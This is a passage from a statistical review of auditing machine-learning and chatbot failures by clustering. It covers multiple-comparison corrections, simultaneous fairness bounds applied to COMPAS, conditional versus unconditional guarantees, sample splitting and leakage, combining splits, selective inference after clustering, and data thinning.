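*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses clusters of this kind. A language model describes the skill that each benchmark question requires, and k-means repeatedly divides the embedded descriptions into smaller clusters, forming a tree. Building the tree doesn't involve the tested model's scores. EvalTree then runs a binomial test on each branch in turn to check whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a branch only if all of its sufficiently large sub-branches pass the same test.

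Zeng and colleagues say that they do not correct for multiple comparisons and that users can allow for them when choosing the threshold. This can work well if the threshold is far from the model's usual accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every topic and the user sets the threshold at 80%. A cluster of 50 questions would need at least 16 errors to be flagged, which would happen by chance in about 2 of every 100,000 clusters. But the same threshold would miss a topic on which the model was 85% accurate. And if accuracy is exactly 80% on many topics, the 5% limit on false positives applies to each test, not to the whole tree.

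*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose reasons why an object detector might fail, such as a bicycle being partly hidden by a person. Another model scores how well each object fits the description, and GH-ESD checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. The default version keeps a hypothesis if the steepest slope in any window of the data is above 0.2, and uses no p-values. An alternative version requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with p < 0.05. In one comparison, GH-ESD produced 102 slices. If an auditor tested 102 false hypotheses, about five would have p-values below 0.05.

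GH-ESD does not normally correct for the number of hypotheses it tests, but Zhang and colleagues report that the alternative version's results were stable when they applied Benjamini-Hochberg. That eases the concern about testing many hypotheses. The correction may not account for the search within each hypothesis, though, because the method looks at several scales and could find a correlation at one of them by chance.

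### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A p-value doesn't measure how large a disparity is. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate a lower bound on the disparity of every group in a collection, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with, say, 95% probability. The auditor can then report whichever group looks worst, because the guarantee covers every group.

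They use the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. In its simplest form, the method would work like this:

1. For each group, calculate the observed disparity, such as its failure rate minus the overall rate.
2. Draw n items from the evaluation set at random, with replacement, and recalculate every disparity.
3. Record the largest amount by which any group's new disparity exceeds its observed one.
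4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value t that 95% of these maximums stay below.
5. Subtract t from every observed disparity to get the lower bounds.

The maximum in step 3 accounts for both the search and the overlap between groups. For example, women under 25 are included among both women and people under 25, so errors in the three estimates tend to coincide, and the correction is smaller than Bonferroni's.

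This simple version fails when some groups are small. A group of three people can have a failure rate of 0% in one draw and 100% in the next, so tiny groups would determine t and every group would get a uselessly low bound. Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each difference by the group's share of the population and its share of the sample, so that small groups count for less. This makes t reliable, but the amount subtracted for a group with share P becomes t/P². A group with 1% of the data would get a correction 2,500 times as large as a group with 50%, even though its standard error is only about seven times as large.

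They fix this by dividing each difference by a scaling factor s before taking the maximum. The lower bound becomes

observed disparity − t × s/P², where s = max(P, 0.01)^(3/2) × σ,

and σ is the standard deviation of the metric across the whole evaluation set. For a group with more than 1% of the data, the correction is now tσ/√P, which grows at the same rate as an ordinary standard error. Below 1%, it grows much faster. A group with 0.1% of the data gets a correction about 32 times as large as the square-root rule would give. The auditor can move the 1% cutoff, and there is a price for the rescaling, since bounds for the largest groups become somewhat looser.

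In one set of simulations, bounds with a stated confidence of 90% all held at once in 81% to 84% of trials with 100 or 200 items, and in 88% of trials with 1,600. The 90% guarantee is for large samples, so an auditor with a small evaluation set should treat the bounds as slightly optimistic.

### The COMPAS audit

Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The data covered 6,781 people, and the groups were combinations of race, sex and age. The paper's introduction gives 58 groups, but a later section gives 48.

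For false positives (people classed as high risk who did not reoffend within two years), they looked for groups whose rate was more than 5 points above average. They didn't use the simultaneous bounds for this. They considered a false alarm less serious than a false assurance of fairness, so they used Benjamini-Hochberg with a false discovery rate of 10%. They prove that the procedure is valid for overlapping groups when the metric is a yes-or-no outcome, because the p-values are then positively related. (The proof assumes that the average rate is known, when in practice they had to estimate it.)

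The audit flagged nearly every group under 25. African-American defendants' higher false positive rate was already well known, but the audit found that the disparity was mainly among the younger ones, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

They used simultaneous 90% intervals for a different measure, the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended. The company behind COMPAS had argued that this was the right measure of fairness. In a single comparison, the share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for white ones, with 90% confidence. The simultaneous intervals covered every combination of race, sex and age, and supported the company's claim of equal treatment for some African-American subgroups but not all.

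### Do clusters belong to the collection?

The COMPAS groups came from a list that anyone could have written before seeing the data. The same bounds can cover clusters if the collection includes every cluster that the algorithm might have returned. This is possible in theory for k-means, because each cluster is a region with flat boundaries halfway between its centre and the others. The collection would be all regions of that shape.

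Cherian and Candès require the collection of groups to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that the groups can divide in every possible way. Regions with a fixed number of flat boundaries meet this condition, but the clusters HDBSCAN can produce may not, because they can take almost any shape.

However, the guarantee is of little use for text embeddings. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide d + 1 items in every possible way. Many embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, and the running example has only 2,000 responses, so some flat boundary will almost certainly have all 400 failures on one side and all 1,600 successes on the other. A bound that covers every such region must cover the one where the failure rate is 100%. The corrections then become so large that the auditor learns nothing about any cluster. The method is practical only if the auditor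 first reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions or collects far more data.

If the auditor keeps the failure codes out of the clustering, a correction for eight tests is enough. If the codes are used, different failures could have led to different clusters, and the correction has to cover every cluster that could have formed. When there are too many possible clusters to list, Cherian and Candès suggest using one part of the data to find a few groups and the rest to test them.

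### Should the guarantee hold on average or for the cluster that won?

All the corrections so far are unconditional, meaning that they limit how often an auditor makes an error across all audits, whichever cluster each audit selects. A conditional guarantee, such as control of the selective type I error, limits the error rate separately among the audits that select each cluster. The two kinds of guarantee can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

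In the running example, the medical cluster has the smallest p-value, 0.0022, and the programming cluster the next smallest, 0.010. A conditional test considers only datasets in which the medical cluster still has the smallest p-value, which here means one below 0.010. If the null hypothesis is true and the clusters are roughly independent, the chance of a p-value of 0.0022 or less among those datasets is about 0.0022/0.010, or 0.21. This conditional p-value is larger than the Bonferroni p-value of 0.018. But if group A had accounted for 22 failures in each of the other seven clusters, the next smallest p-value would have been 0.76 and the conditional p-value about 0.003, smaller than Bonferroni's.

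To show why they prefer the conditional guarantee, Neufeld and colleagues simulated a competition in which one candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others had a true value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise. They then calculated 90% intervals for whichever candidate scored highest:

| | Bonferroni interval | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 98.3% | 85.2% |
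| The best candidate won | 100% | 93.6% |
| Another candidate won | 81.1% | 0% |

These figures imply that the wrong candidate won about 9% of the time. The Bonferroni intervals contained the true value more often than required overall, but less often than required when the wrong candidate won. Neufeld and colleagues say that someone who adopts the winning policy on this evidence can be "wrong twice", first about which policy is best and then about how well it works. An auditor who names the wrong cluster runs the same risk. Neufeld and colleagues add that unconditional coverage does not lead naturally to a p-value for the selected hypothesis, because it averages over different selections.

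Goeman and Solari disagree. They treat selection and testing as a single procedure and judge it by what it finally reports. Conditioning discards the information used for selection, which may include good evidence. In the running example, a p-value below 0.010 is unusual if the null hypothesis is true, but the conditional test does not count this as evidence. They show that for any conditional method there is an unconditional one that rejects at least as many hypotheses with the same overall error rate. They call this result trivial, since the unconditional method can make the same rejections as the conditional one, but they also work through cases where it rejects more. The result does not settle the dispute, because it assumes that the overall error rate is the one that matters.

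Conditional intervals can also be extremely wide when other candidates are close to the selected one, as in the running example. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that a common type of conditional interval has infinite expected length. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept that an unconditional guarantee may sometimes be more realistic.

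*Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) replies that unconditional methods don't account for how selection affects the way people interpret an estimate. It also reports applications in which conditional intervals were narrower than simultaneous ones. This fits the running example, where the better method depended on how close the runner-up was.

Some methods try to avoid the weaknesses of both conditional and simultaneous intervals. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a hybrid that uses a conditional interval when the signal is strong and a simultaneous one otherwise. Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" adjusts to the number of clusters that could plausibly be the worst. With eight equally bad clusters and normally distributed estimates, its 95% interval would extend up to 2.73 standard errors on either side of the estimate, as with Bonferroni. If one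 cluster were far worse than the rest, this would shrink towards the ordinary 1.96. Both methods' guarantees are only unconditional.

An unconditional correction suits an audit that screens many clusters and publishes all the results, because readers can see the other clusters and the aim is to limit errors across the whole list. The conditional guarantee is more relevant when an audit names one cluster and states the size of its disparity, because the accused company will want to know how reliable such claims are when the audit has picked the wrong cluster. But making some correction matters more than which of the two is used. When the wrong cluster was selected in the simulation, the Bonferroni intervals contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 0% for the uncorrected intervals.

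## Does holding out part of the evaluation set solve the problem?

Sample splitting means finding clusters on one part of the items and testing them on the rest. Experts seem to disagree about whether it works. Holstege and colleagues recommend it for bias audits, and in their simulation the false differences disappeared on held-out data. But Gao and colleagues write that it "does not provide a valid way" to test for a difference between clusters. In *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, Chen and Gao (2023) also consider it inadequate.

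Both sides are right because they test different things. Gao and her coauthors test the features that the algorithm clustered, while auditors usually test failures or group attributes.

### Why held-out items don't rescue a content test

Clustering half of the items leaves the other half without clusters. The analyst has to look at a held-out item's features to assign it to a cluster, so a test of those features uses them twice. Neufeld and colleagues write that this point "remains a source of confusion" among scientists.

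Gao and colleagues showed the problem on simulated data with no real groups. They clustered a training set, assigned each test item to a cluster based on its three nearest training items, and compared the clusters using only the test items. The p-values were still far too small.

Holding out data is like sorting a new batch of identical parcels by their readings on the unreliable scale, rather than weighing the already sorted parcels again. The new "heavy" pile will therefore also have a higher average reading, even though the parcels all weigh the same.

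The median split shows both cases. Take 200 values from a standard normal distribution, and give each one a 20% chance of being a failure and a 50% chance of belonging to group A, both unrelated to its value. The median of the first 100 values will be close to 0, so the analyst fixes the rule "above 0 is the upper cluster" and applies it to the other 100:

| Tested on the 100 held-out items | Expected in upper cluster | Expected in lower cluster | False positives at the 0.05 level |
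|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 0.80 | −0.80 | Nearly 100% |
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% | About 5% |
| Share from group A | 50% | 50% | About 5% |

The t statistic for the value itself is about 13. It was 18.7 without splitting, and it dropped only because the test has half as many items.

The last two tests would have been valid on all 200 items, because the rule did not use failures or groups. Splitting becomes useful if the analyst tries every cut and keeps the one where the failure rates differ most. An ordinary test on the items used for that search would produce far too many false positives, but the false positive rate on the held-out items is still about 5%, because their failure codes did not influence the cut.

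### How to run a hold-out test

1. Divide the items at random into a discovery part and a held-out part. Keep related items, such as one user's conversations, on the same side.
2. Cluster and explore the discovery part freely. The auditor can use failure codes and group labels here, try many settings, and discard clusters that make no sense.
3. Write down the embedding model, the rule for assigning new items to clusters, the hypotheses and the test. From now on, nothing changes.
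4. Assign the held-out items to clusters, with their scores and group labels hidden.
5. Run each planned test once.
6. Correct for the number of hypotheses carried over from the discovery part. If the auditor explored 500 comparisons and carried over three, the correction is for three.

The rule in step 3 is a frozen cluster rule. It must not use an item's score or group attribute, or anything that reveals them. Domino's rule violates this requirement when it uses the true label. K-means provides a rule that assigns each new item to the cluster with the nearest centre. Hierarchical clustering doesn't provide a rule for new items, so the auditor has to add one, such as the nearest-neighbour method in the simulation above. The original description of HBAC also lacked such a rule, so Holstege and colleagues added one.

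Splitting has two advantages over most other corrections, according to Neufeld and colleagues. Ordinary tests work on the held-out part, and the auditor can explore the rest without a plan or a record. Splitting also provides the conditional guarantee that they favour. Whichever cluster the auditor picks, even the wrong one, a 95% interval from the held-out items contains that cluster's true failure rate 95% of the time. The estimate also avoids the winner's curse, because it doesn't use the items that made the cluster look bad.

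### How held-out data leaks into the discovery

This approach depends on the held-out part being independent of the discovery part. An auditor can easily break that independence, for example by testing a cluster, getting a p-value of 0.08, changing the number of clusters and testing again. The held-out part has then helped to choose the clusters. Holstege and colleagues avoided this by tuning their settings only on the discovery part.

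Using a language model to name the clusters can cause a less visible leak. Suppose the auditor gives the model all the items, including which ones the chatbot failed on, and the model names one cluster "drug doses for children" because many of the held-out failures fit that description. If the auditor then uses the description to decide which items belong, the held-out failures have influenced the cluster's membership. The auditor should give the naming model only the discovery part. If a language model also assigns the held-out items to clusters, it should receive the prompts but not the responses or scores.

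Near-duplicate prompts carry information across the split even if the auditor does everything else correctly. In the earlier example of 20 clusters with 50 prompts each and a true failure rate of 10%, the worst cluster had an average failure rate of 18.5%. If half of that cluster's held-out prompts are reworded copies of discovery prompts, and the model fails on a copy whenever it fails on the original, the failure rate on the held-out prompts will average about 14% instead of 10%. The auditor can prevent this by grouping near-duplicates before splitting and keeping each group on one side.

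The same applies to people who appear more than once. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) points out that when observations come in related groups, the analyst has to keep each group whole when splitting the data. Observations can also be related because they are close in time. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025), which compares the accuracy of forecasts, splits the data by date and leaves a gap between the two periods so that the two parts are nearly independent. An auditor with a year of chat logs could do the same, since conversations on neighbouring days often concern the same news.

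### Counting politicians, not responses

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points on related items. They wrote about 1,000 sentence templates for each of several tasks, such as judging a politician's leadership, and inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right answer, so changing the name should have made no difference. They tested 16 models in three languages with four prompt formats.

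Each politician accounts for 796,800 of these. Before testing, Elbouanani and colleagues averaged all of a politician's scores into one number, so that the sample size was the number of politicians. If two responses about the same politician had a correlation of 0.01, treating every response as independent would have made the standard error for a comparison between groups of politicians about 89 times too small.

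Real differences can remain after the averaging. Models scored female politicians higher than male ones by about one standard deviation of the politicians' average scores, which is roughly 12 standard errors with 197 women and 784 men.

Splitting the responses at random would not have given an independent test either. Every politician would have had around 400,000 responses in each half, and nearly the same average score in both. If politicians whose names begin with K happened to score badly, they would score badly in both halves, and the held-out data would seem to confirm a pattern that was due to chance. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about politicians in general has to split the data by politician, so that all the responses for any one politician fall in the same half.

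### What splitting costs

A test on fewer items is more likely to miss a real problem. Suppose an auditor sorts 4,000 prompts into ten clusters without using the failure codes. One cluster contains 200 prompts, and the model fails on 20% of them, compared with 10% of the other 3,800. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.1 × 0.9/3,800) = 0.0287,

so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 3.5. With a Bonferroni correction for ten clusters, z has to exceed 2.81, and the cluster passes. If the auditor holds out half the prompts and finds the same failure rates there, z is only about 2.5, and the cluster fails.

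However, the choice of test matters. The formula above allows the two failure rates to differ, but under the null hypothesis they are equal. Pearson's chi-square test, which Holstege and colleagues used, therefore estimates a single rate of 10.5%. This gives a z of about 4.5 on all the data and 3.2 on half of it, so the cluster is significant in both cases. With Fisher's exact test, the cluster is also significant on half the data, but barely, with a p-value of about 0.004 against a threshold of 0.005.

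Observed rates vary from sample to sample, so it is more useful to know how often each design would detect the problem. These are approximate figures for the chi-square test, assuming that the other nine clusters are of equal size:

| Design | Required z | Chance of detecting the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Test all ten clusters on all 4,000 prompts | 2.81 | 91% |
| Test all ten on the held-out half | 2.81 | 64% |
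| Test only the worst cluster from the discovery half | 1.96 | 77% |

Carrying only one hypothesis over to the held-out half recovers part of the lost power, since a single test needs no Bonferroni correction. The detection rate is still below 91%, partly because the wrong cluster sometimes looks worst in the discovery half.

The running example gives a similar result. If an auditor held out half of the 400 failures and found the same proportions, 17 of the 25 failures in the medical cluster would come from group A, and the p-value would be about 0.03. Correcting for eight clusters on the full data gave 0.018. The clustering used only text, so the simple correction is better here. Splitting is worth the smaller test sample when the clustering used the quantity under test, or when nobody knows how many hypotheses the auditor considered.

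The size of the held-out part matters too. The 80/20 split in the Dutch audit left 42,920 students for testing, which was plenty. With 4,000 prompts, the same split would leave about 40 of the cluster's 200 prompts for testing, and z would fall to about 2.0. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* usually puts less than half of the data in the discovery part, because its clustering method needs relatively little data to find the right clusters. Clusters of text are seldom so clear, so an auditor who makes the discovery part too small may test the wrong clusters.

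Statisticians disagree about how serious the loss is. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (2020) revisits an idealized example by the statistician David Cox in which splitting was about 80% efficient, and describes this as quite high. But Goeman and Solari show that splitting is "inadmissible" as a conditional method for controlling the family-wise error rate, meaning that a better method offers the same guarantee. One way to improve on splitting is data carving, which selects the hypothesis on one part of the data but tests it on all the data, correcting for the selection. Neufeld and colleagues agree that carving is more powerful, but ordinary tests no longer work and software for it is not readily available.

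### Rare clusters and unlucky splits

Clustering only half the data may miss small clusters. Suppose the auditor uses HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of ten, and the full data contain a cluster of 12 failures, about the average size in ProbeLLM. A random half of the data has only about a 2% chance of including ten or more of them. Halving the minimum size would help the auditor find the cluster, but the held-out half would contain only about six of its failures to test. Even if five of those six came from group A, compared with 47% of all failures, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.08.

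At worst, the held-out part contains no items from the cluster. This happened in simulations by Neufeld and colleagues using regression trees and 200 observations. The confidence interval then runs from minus infinity to infinity, which is valid but useless.

The result also depends on which items fall in which part. If the auditor tests all ten clusters on a random half of the data, the cluster of 200, with observed failure rates of 20% and 10%, will show a significant difference in roughly two splits out of three. Two auditors who split the same data independently would therefore disagree more than 40% of the time.

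An auditor, whether dishonest or just hopeful, can easily keep changing the random seed used to split the evaluation set until the result is significant, then report only the last split. Fixing the seed in advance prevents this, but the conclusion still depends on which split that seed happens to produce.

### Combining several splits

An auditor can reduce the role of luck by repeating the whole procedure with different splits and combining the p-values. The p-values are related, because they come from the same data, so the auditor can't treat them as independent evidence. Several rules are valid regardless of how they are related. Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20:

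| Rule | Calculation | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 2 × 0.049 | 0.099 |
| Twice the median | 2 × 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Smallest, times the number of splits | 5 × 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Hommel's rule | 2.28 × 0.005 | 0.011 |

Hommel's rule multiplies each p-value by 5 divided by its rank, takes the smallest result (0.005 here), and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28, to correct for choosing the smallest result across all the ranks. The auditor has to choose one rule in advance because the four rules give different combined p-values.

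*Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) uses rules of this kind, typically with three to ten splits, and reports that these rules often make up for the power lost by splitting. *Testing Mediation Effects Using Logic of Boolean Matrices* (2020) takes the 15th percentile of the p-values and divides it by 0.15. It also uses each half in turn for discovery and testing.

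Combining p-values can weaken a result, though. If every split gave a p-value of 0.03, the combined p-value, which is twice the average, would be 0.06. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that the factor of 2 can't simply be lowered, even though random splits are interchangeable. The book's alternative is the e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a value of 20 or more then occurs at most 5% of the time. The plain average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, so no doubling is needed.

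*Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) shows that combining results from 200 random splits greatly reduces the chance that a second analyst, using different splits, will reach the opposite conclusion. That chance approaches zero as the number of splits grows. The analyst doesn't have to fix the number beforehand, because the algorithm in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) adds splits sequentially and still controls the type I error rate, with either p-values or e-values. For estimates rather than tests, *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) provides a central limit theorem, which supports approximate confidence intervals in large samples.

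Another problem with repeated splits in a clustering audit is that each split produces its own clusters. The first split may produce a medical cluster, the second a cluster about medicines and diets, and the third nothing similar. The five p-values then concern five different hypotheses. The combined p-value is still a valid test of the broad null hypothesis that failure is unrelated to what the prompts are about, but rejecting that hypothesis does not establish a result for the medical cluster in particular.

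Cross-fitting has the same limitation. The auditor finds the worst cluster in each half and measures its failure rate in the other half, so every item contributes to both discovery and testing. The average of the two rates is an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate of clusters chosen this way. But unless the two clusters cover the same topic, it doesn't estimate the failure rate of either one. To combine the two halves into a single test, the auditor can double the smaller of their p-values.

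### Collecting new responses instead

An auditor of a chatbot can often avoid splitting the evaluation set by generating more data. They can use the whole set to find a hypothesis, write it down, and then test it on the model's responses to new prompts. This is impractical if each item is a patient or a court case, but a few thousand chatbot responses usually cost little.

The auditor can also concentrate new prompts on the suspicious cluster, which contained only one in 20 of the original 4,000 prompts. If the auditor writes 500 new prompts on that cluster's topic and 500 on others, and the failure rates are again 20% and 10%, the chi-square test gives a z of about 4.4. That is nearly as large as the original 4.5, with a quarter of the prompts, and the auditor tests only one hypothesis.

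The auditor should write the new prompts from a description of the topic and check with the frozen rule that they belong to the cluster. Rewording the known failures would bring back the problem of near-duplicates. Resending the old prompts would show whether the model fails on them consistently, but not how it handles other prompts on the topic. The auditor should also test the same version of the model, since a company may update a chatbot between the two rounds.

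A greater worry is that invented prompts may differ from what real users write. Elbouanani and colleagues checked their synthetic sentences against real news articles, social media posts, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For each language, they measured how strongly each model favoured each politician, party, company or news source in both kinds of text. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and most were above 0.8. This is good evidence that synthetic text can be used to find which names a model favours, but weaker evidence about failure rates, because the names could rank in the same order in both kinds of text even if the model made many more errors on one.

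When the items are people, the auditor may have to wait for new cases. The Dutch audit covered two years, but Holstege and colleagues formed new clusters for 2019 instead of applying the 2014 clustering rule. The similar results suggest that the pattern lasted, but they do not test the original clusters. Eligibility for the grant had also changed, which would have made the old rule difficult to apply.

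## Which corrections from the clustering literature work on audit data?

Sometimes an auditor has too few cases to hold any back for testing and no way to collect more. Statisticians have developed methods that use every case for both clustering and testing, mostly for biologists who cluster cells by gene activity.

Conditional p-values, which are calculated using only datasets that would have produced the same clusters, seldom fit an audit because they test whether clusters differ in the features that formed them. Data thinning works well if the auditor can run each prompt several times. Synthetic nulls, which repeat the whole analysis on artificial data with no real difference, can work for almost any procedure that a computer can repeat, but only if the artificial data are realistic enough.

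### Sliding two clusters together

Suppose an algorithm has found two clusters. Gao and colleagues vary the distance between the clusters' means by sliding the clusters along the line between them, without changing either cluster's shape or moving any other items. At each distance, they check whether the algorithm would still return the same two clusters. In one of their examples, the means were 4 apart, and the algorithm returned both clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more.

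The distances at which the clusters come back form a set S. The p-value is

p = 1 − F(d; σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), S),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the clusters and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature. F(d; c, S) is the probability of a distance of d or less under a c·χ distribution truncated to S. With q features, χ is the length of a list of q independent standard normal values. Multiplying it by c gives the distances that chance would produce between groups fixed in advance, and truncating it to S discards those at which the algorithm would have returned other clusters.

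In the median split of 200 normal values, for example, the means of the two halves are 1.60 apart. Since c is √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14, the difference is more than 11 standard errors in an ordinary test. But moving the halves toward each other by more than the gap between the two middle values makes them overlap, and a new median split then gives different clusters. That gap averages only 0.0125, so S starts at about 1.59. Among distances of at least 1.59, a distance of 1.60 is not unusual, and the p-value is about 0.37. It falls below 0.05 only if the gap is at least three times its average size, which happens in about 5% of samples.

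The same calculation gives the chance of detecting real groups. Suppose 100 of the values come from each of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1:

| Distance between the true means | Chance that the conditional p-value is below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 85% |

With groups labelled in advance, an ordinary test would almost always detect even a distance of 1. The conditional test is much weaker because finding the clusters has used up most of the information in the data.

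One way to recover some power is to add a little random noise before selecting the hypothesis, then test that hypothesis on all the original data, conditional on its selection. Neufeld and colleagues tried this with regression trees. Their intervals were narrower than those from sample splitting or thinning when the selected groups were equally accurate, and they avoided the extreme widths of ordinary conditional intervals. But a statistician has to derive a new distribution for each selection rule, and the review's comparison of clustering methods does not include such a method.

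### Other algorithms and single features

Gao and colleagues can calculate S exactly for hierarchical clustering. Moving a whole cluster does not change the distances between its members, so whenever the algorithm returns both clusters again, it has made the same merges in the same order.

K-means is harder because different sequences of assignments can end in the same clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2023) solves this by also requiring every intermediate assignment to stay the same. The p-value remains valid, but the extra condition makes S smaller and reduces power.

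Chen and Gao's 2023 test checks whether two clusters differ in a single feature, such as the activity of one gene. It moves the clusters only in that feature and any others correlated with it, and compares the observed difference with a truncated normal distribution instead of a truncated χ. For k-means, the test also depends on the full sequence of assignments, and Neufeld and colleagues found its performance "surprisingly sensitive" to the random seed that sets the starting points.

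### When nobody knows the noise level

All of these formulas need σ. To estimate it, the analyst has to know which items belong together, which is what the clustering was meant to find out. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (Yun and Barber, 2023) shows that the two obvious estimates fail in opposite ways.

The spread within the clusters underestimates σ if the algorithm has cut a single group in two. In the median split, the estimate is 0.60 instead of 1, which raises the false positive rate of the conditional test from 5% to about 34%. The spread of the whole dataset overestimates σ if there are separate groups. With two groups four standard deviations apart, the estimate is about 2.2, and the chance of detecting the groups falls from 85% to about 45%.

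Yun and Barber avoid estimating σ by using the ratio of the spread between the two clusters to the spread within them. However, their null hypothesis is stricter, since it requires every item in the two clusters to have the same underlying mean. Gao and colleagues only require the average of these means to be the same in both clusters. The basic version of Yun and Barber's test also assumes that all features are equally noisy and unrelated to each other, which is rarely true.

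In October 2026, Chen and Gao published a test that uses the same strict null hypothesis and allows any pattern of noise and correlation. It randomly rearranges the items in the two clusters, keeping their overall mean and covariance fixed, and reruns the clustering. It keeps a rearrangement only if the algorithm returns the same two clusters. The p-value is roughly the share of kept rearrangements in which the clusters are at least as well separated as in the real data. Because the test only needs to rerun the algorithm, it works with any clustering method that always gives the same result on the same data.

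In one simulation, this test rejected 5.7% of true null hypotheses and detected 99% of real differences. Chen and Witten's test had a 16.1% false positive rate when it used the within-cluster estimate, and it detected only 18% of the real differences when it used the spread of the whole dataset.

Chen and Gao also tried their test on text. They took 300 drug reviews, 100 each from people treated for depression, acne and birth control, and reduced the embeddings to 20 dimensions. K-means with three clusters nearly recovered the three conditions, and their test gave p-values from 0.0005 to 0.005 for the three pairs of clusters. They then ran k-means with two clusters on 75 reviews of birth control drugs with ratings of 4 or less out of 10. An ordinary test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for the difference between the clusters, while their test gave 0.14.

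This is the closest published example to a content test on clustered failures, but an auditor would have to reduce the number of embedding dimensions too. Many embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, and the test needs at least two more items than dimensions, so two clusters of 50 failures allow at most 98. The data should also be roughly normally distributed. In Chen and Gao's simulations, the test produced too many false positives on heavy-tailed data after one kind of hierarchical clustering, but not after k-means.

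### Covering more of the analysis

Spectral clustering, another common method, links each item to its nearest neighbours, then divides the resulting network. In *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation*, Nakamura (2026) points out that as two clusters move together, the network changes only at a limited number of distances. The clusters cannot change between those distances, so the algorithm needs to run only once per interval. Nakamura's method does not cover networks whose links weaken gradually with distance.

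Analysts often remove outliers and discard features before clustering, and these steps also depend on the data. In *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference*, Miyata, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) condition on the outliers removed and the features selected as well as the clusters. Their software can combine two methods of removing outliers, two of selecting features, and either k-means or DBSCAN, a relative of the algorithm that ProbeLLM uses. The analyst specifies the steps, and the software computes the p-value. Mizui and colleagues cover clustering on a neural network's compressed version of the data.

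The test must also condition on how the clusters being compared were chosen. If the plan was to test the two largest clusters, Nakamura conditions on those two being the largest as well as on their appearing in the output. This is possible because the selection rule is precise. An auditor who reads through eight clusters and picks the most worrying pair has no such rule to condition on. Neufeld and colleagues consider conditional p-values unsuitable for hypotheses that come from unrecorded exploration.

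### Why conditional p-values seldom answer an auditor's question

The single-feature test does not suit an auditor who has added failure codes to the embedding and wants to test whether one cluster has a higher failure rate. The test assumes that each score is an underlying mean plus normal noise, but a pass/fail score can only be 0 or 1. To calculate S, the auditor would have to shift all of a cluster's failure codes up or down, and a shift of 0.1 would turn the 0s and 1s into 0.1s and 1.1s, which are impossible scores. Group labels have the same problem.

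If the clustering ignored the failure codes, sliding them would not change the clusters, so S would include every distance and no correction would be needed. An auditor can then use Fisher's exact test, which doesn't assume normal data.

That leaves content tests, and the noise model fits even those awkwardly. When biologists measure a cell, some of the noise comes from the measurement. A prompt always has the same embedding, so an auditor has to treat variation in how people phrase the same request as the noise. The auditor can then use the p-value to judge whether two clusters of failures differ by more than phrasing would explain, but not to learn which people the audited model fails.

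### Splitting each observation in two

Data thinning makes two observations out of one. If a value Y comes from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, the analyst chooses a share ε of the information to spend on discovery and draws a random number ζ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ². The two parts are

discovery part = εY + ζ and test part = (1 − ε)Y − ζ.

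The discovery part and the test part add up to Y. For example, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a value of Y = 1.2 and a random draw of ζ = 0.3 give a discovery part of 0.9 and a test part of 0.3. Both parts contain Y, which makes them rise and fall together, but ζ enters them with opposite signs, which moves them in opposite directions. The two effects cancel exactly, and for normal data this makes the parts independent.

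If an analyst thins the 200 values and splits them at the median of their discovery parts, the test parts in the two halves have the same expected average, and an ordinary t-test is valid. Each value's test part serves the same purpose as a second weighing of one of the identical parcels. Thinning also keeps every item in its cluster, so unlike sample splitting, it needs no rule for assigning new items.

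But the cancellation depends on σ. If the analyst uses the within-cluster estimate of 0.60, ζ is too small, and the two parts have a correlation of about 0.47. The t-test on the test parts then gives a t of about 5.7, even though the data contain no groups. If the analyst overestimates σ, the correlation is negative, so the cluster with the higher discovery parts tends to have the lower test parts.

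An analyst cannot thin a single observation when the covariance of its features is unknown. Chen and Gao explain that an analyst with many observations can still create two independent parts, but only by mixing the observations. An item clustered in one part then has no counterpart to test in the other.

### Running each prompt ten times

Thinning also works for binomial data, meaning the number of failures in a fixed number of independent runs. Suppose an auditor runs a prompt ten times and the chatbot fails four times. The auditor picks five of the runs at random for discovery and keeps the other five for testing. The probability that the discovery half contains k of the four failures is

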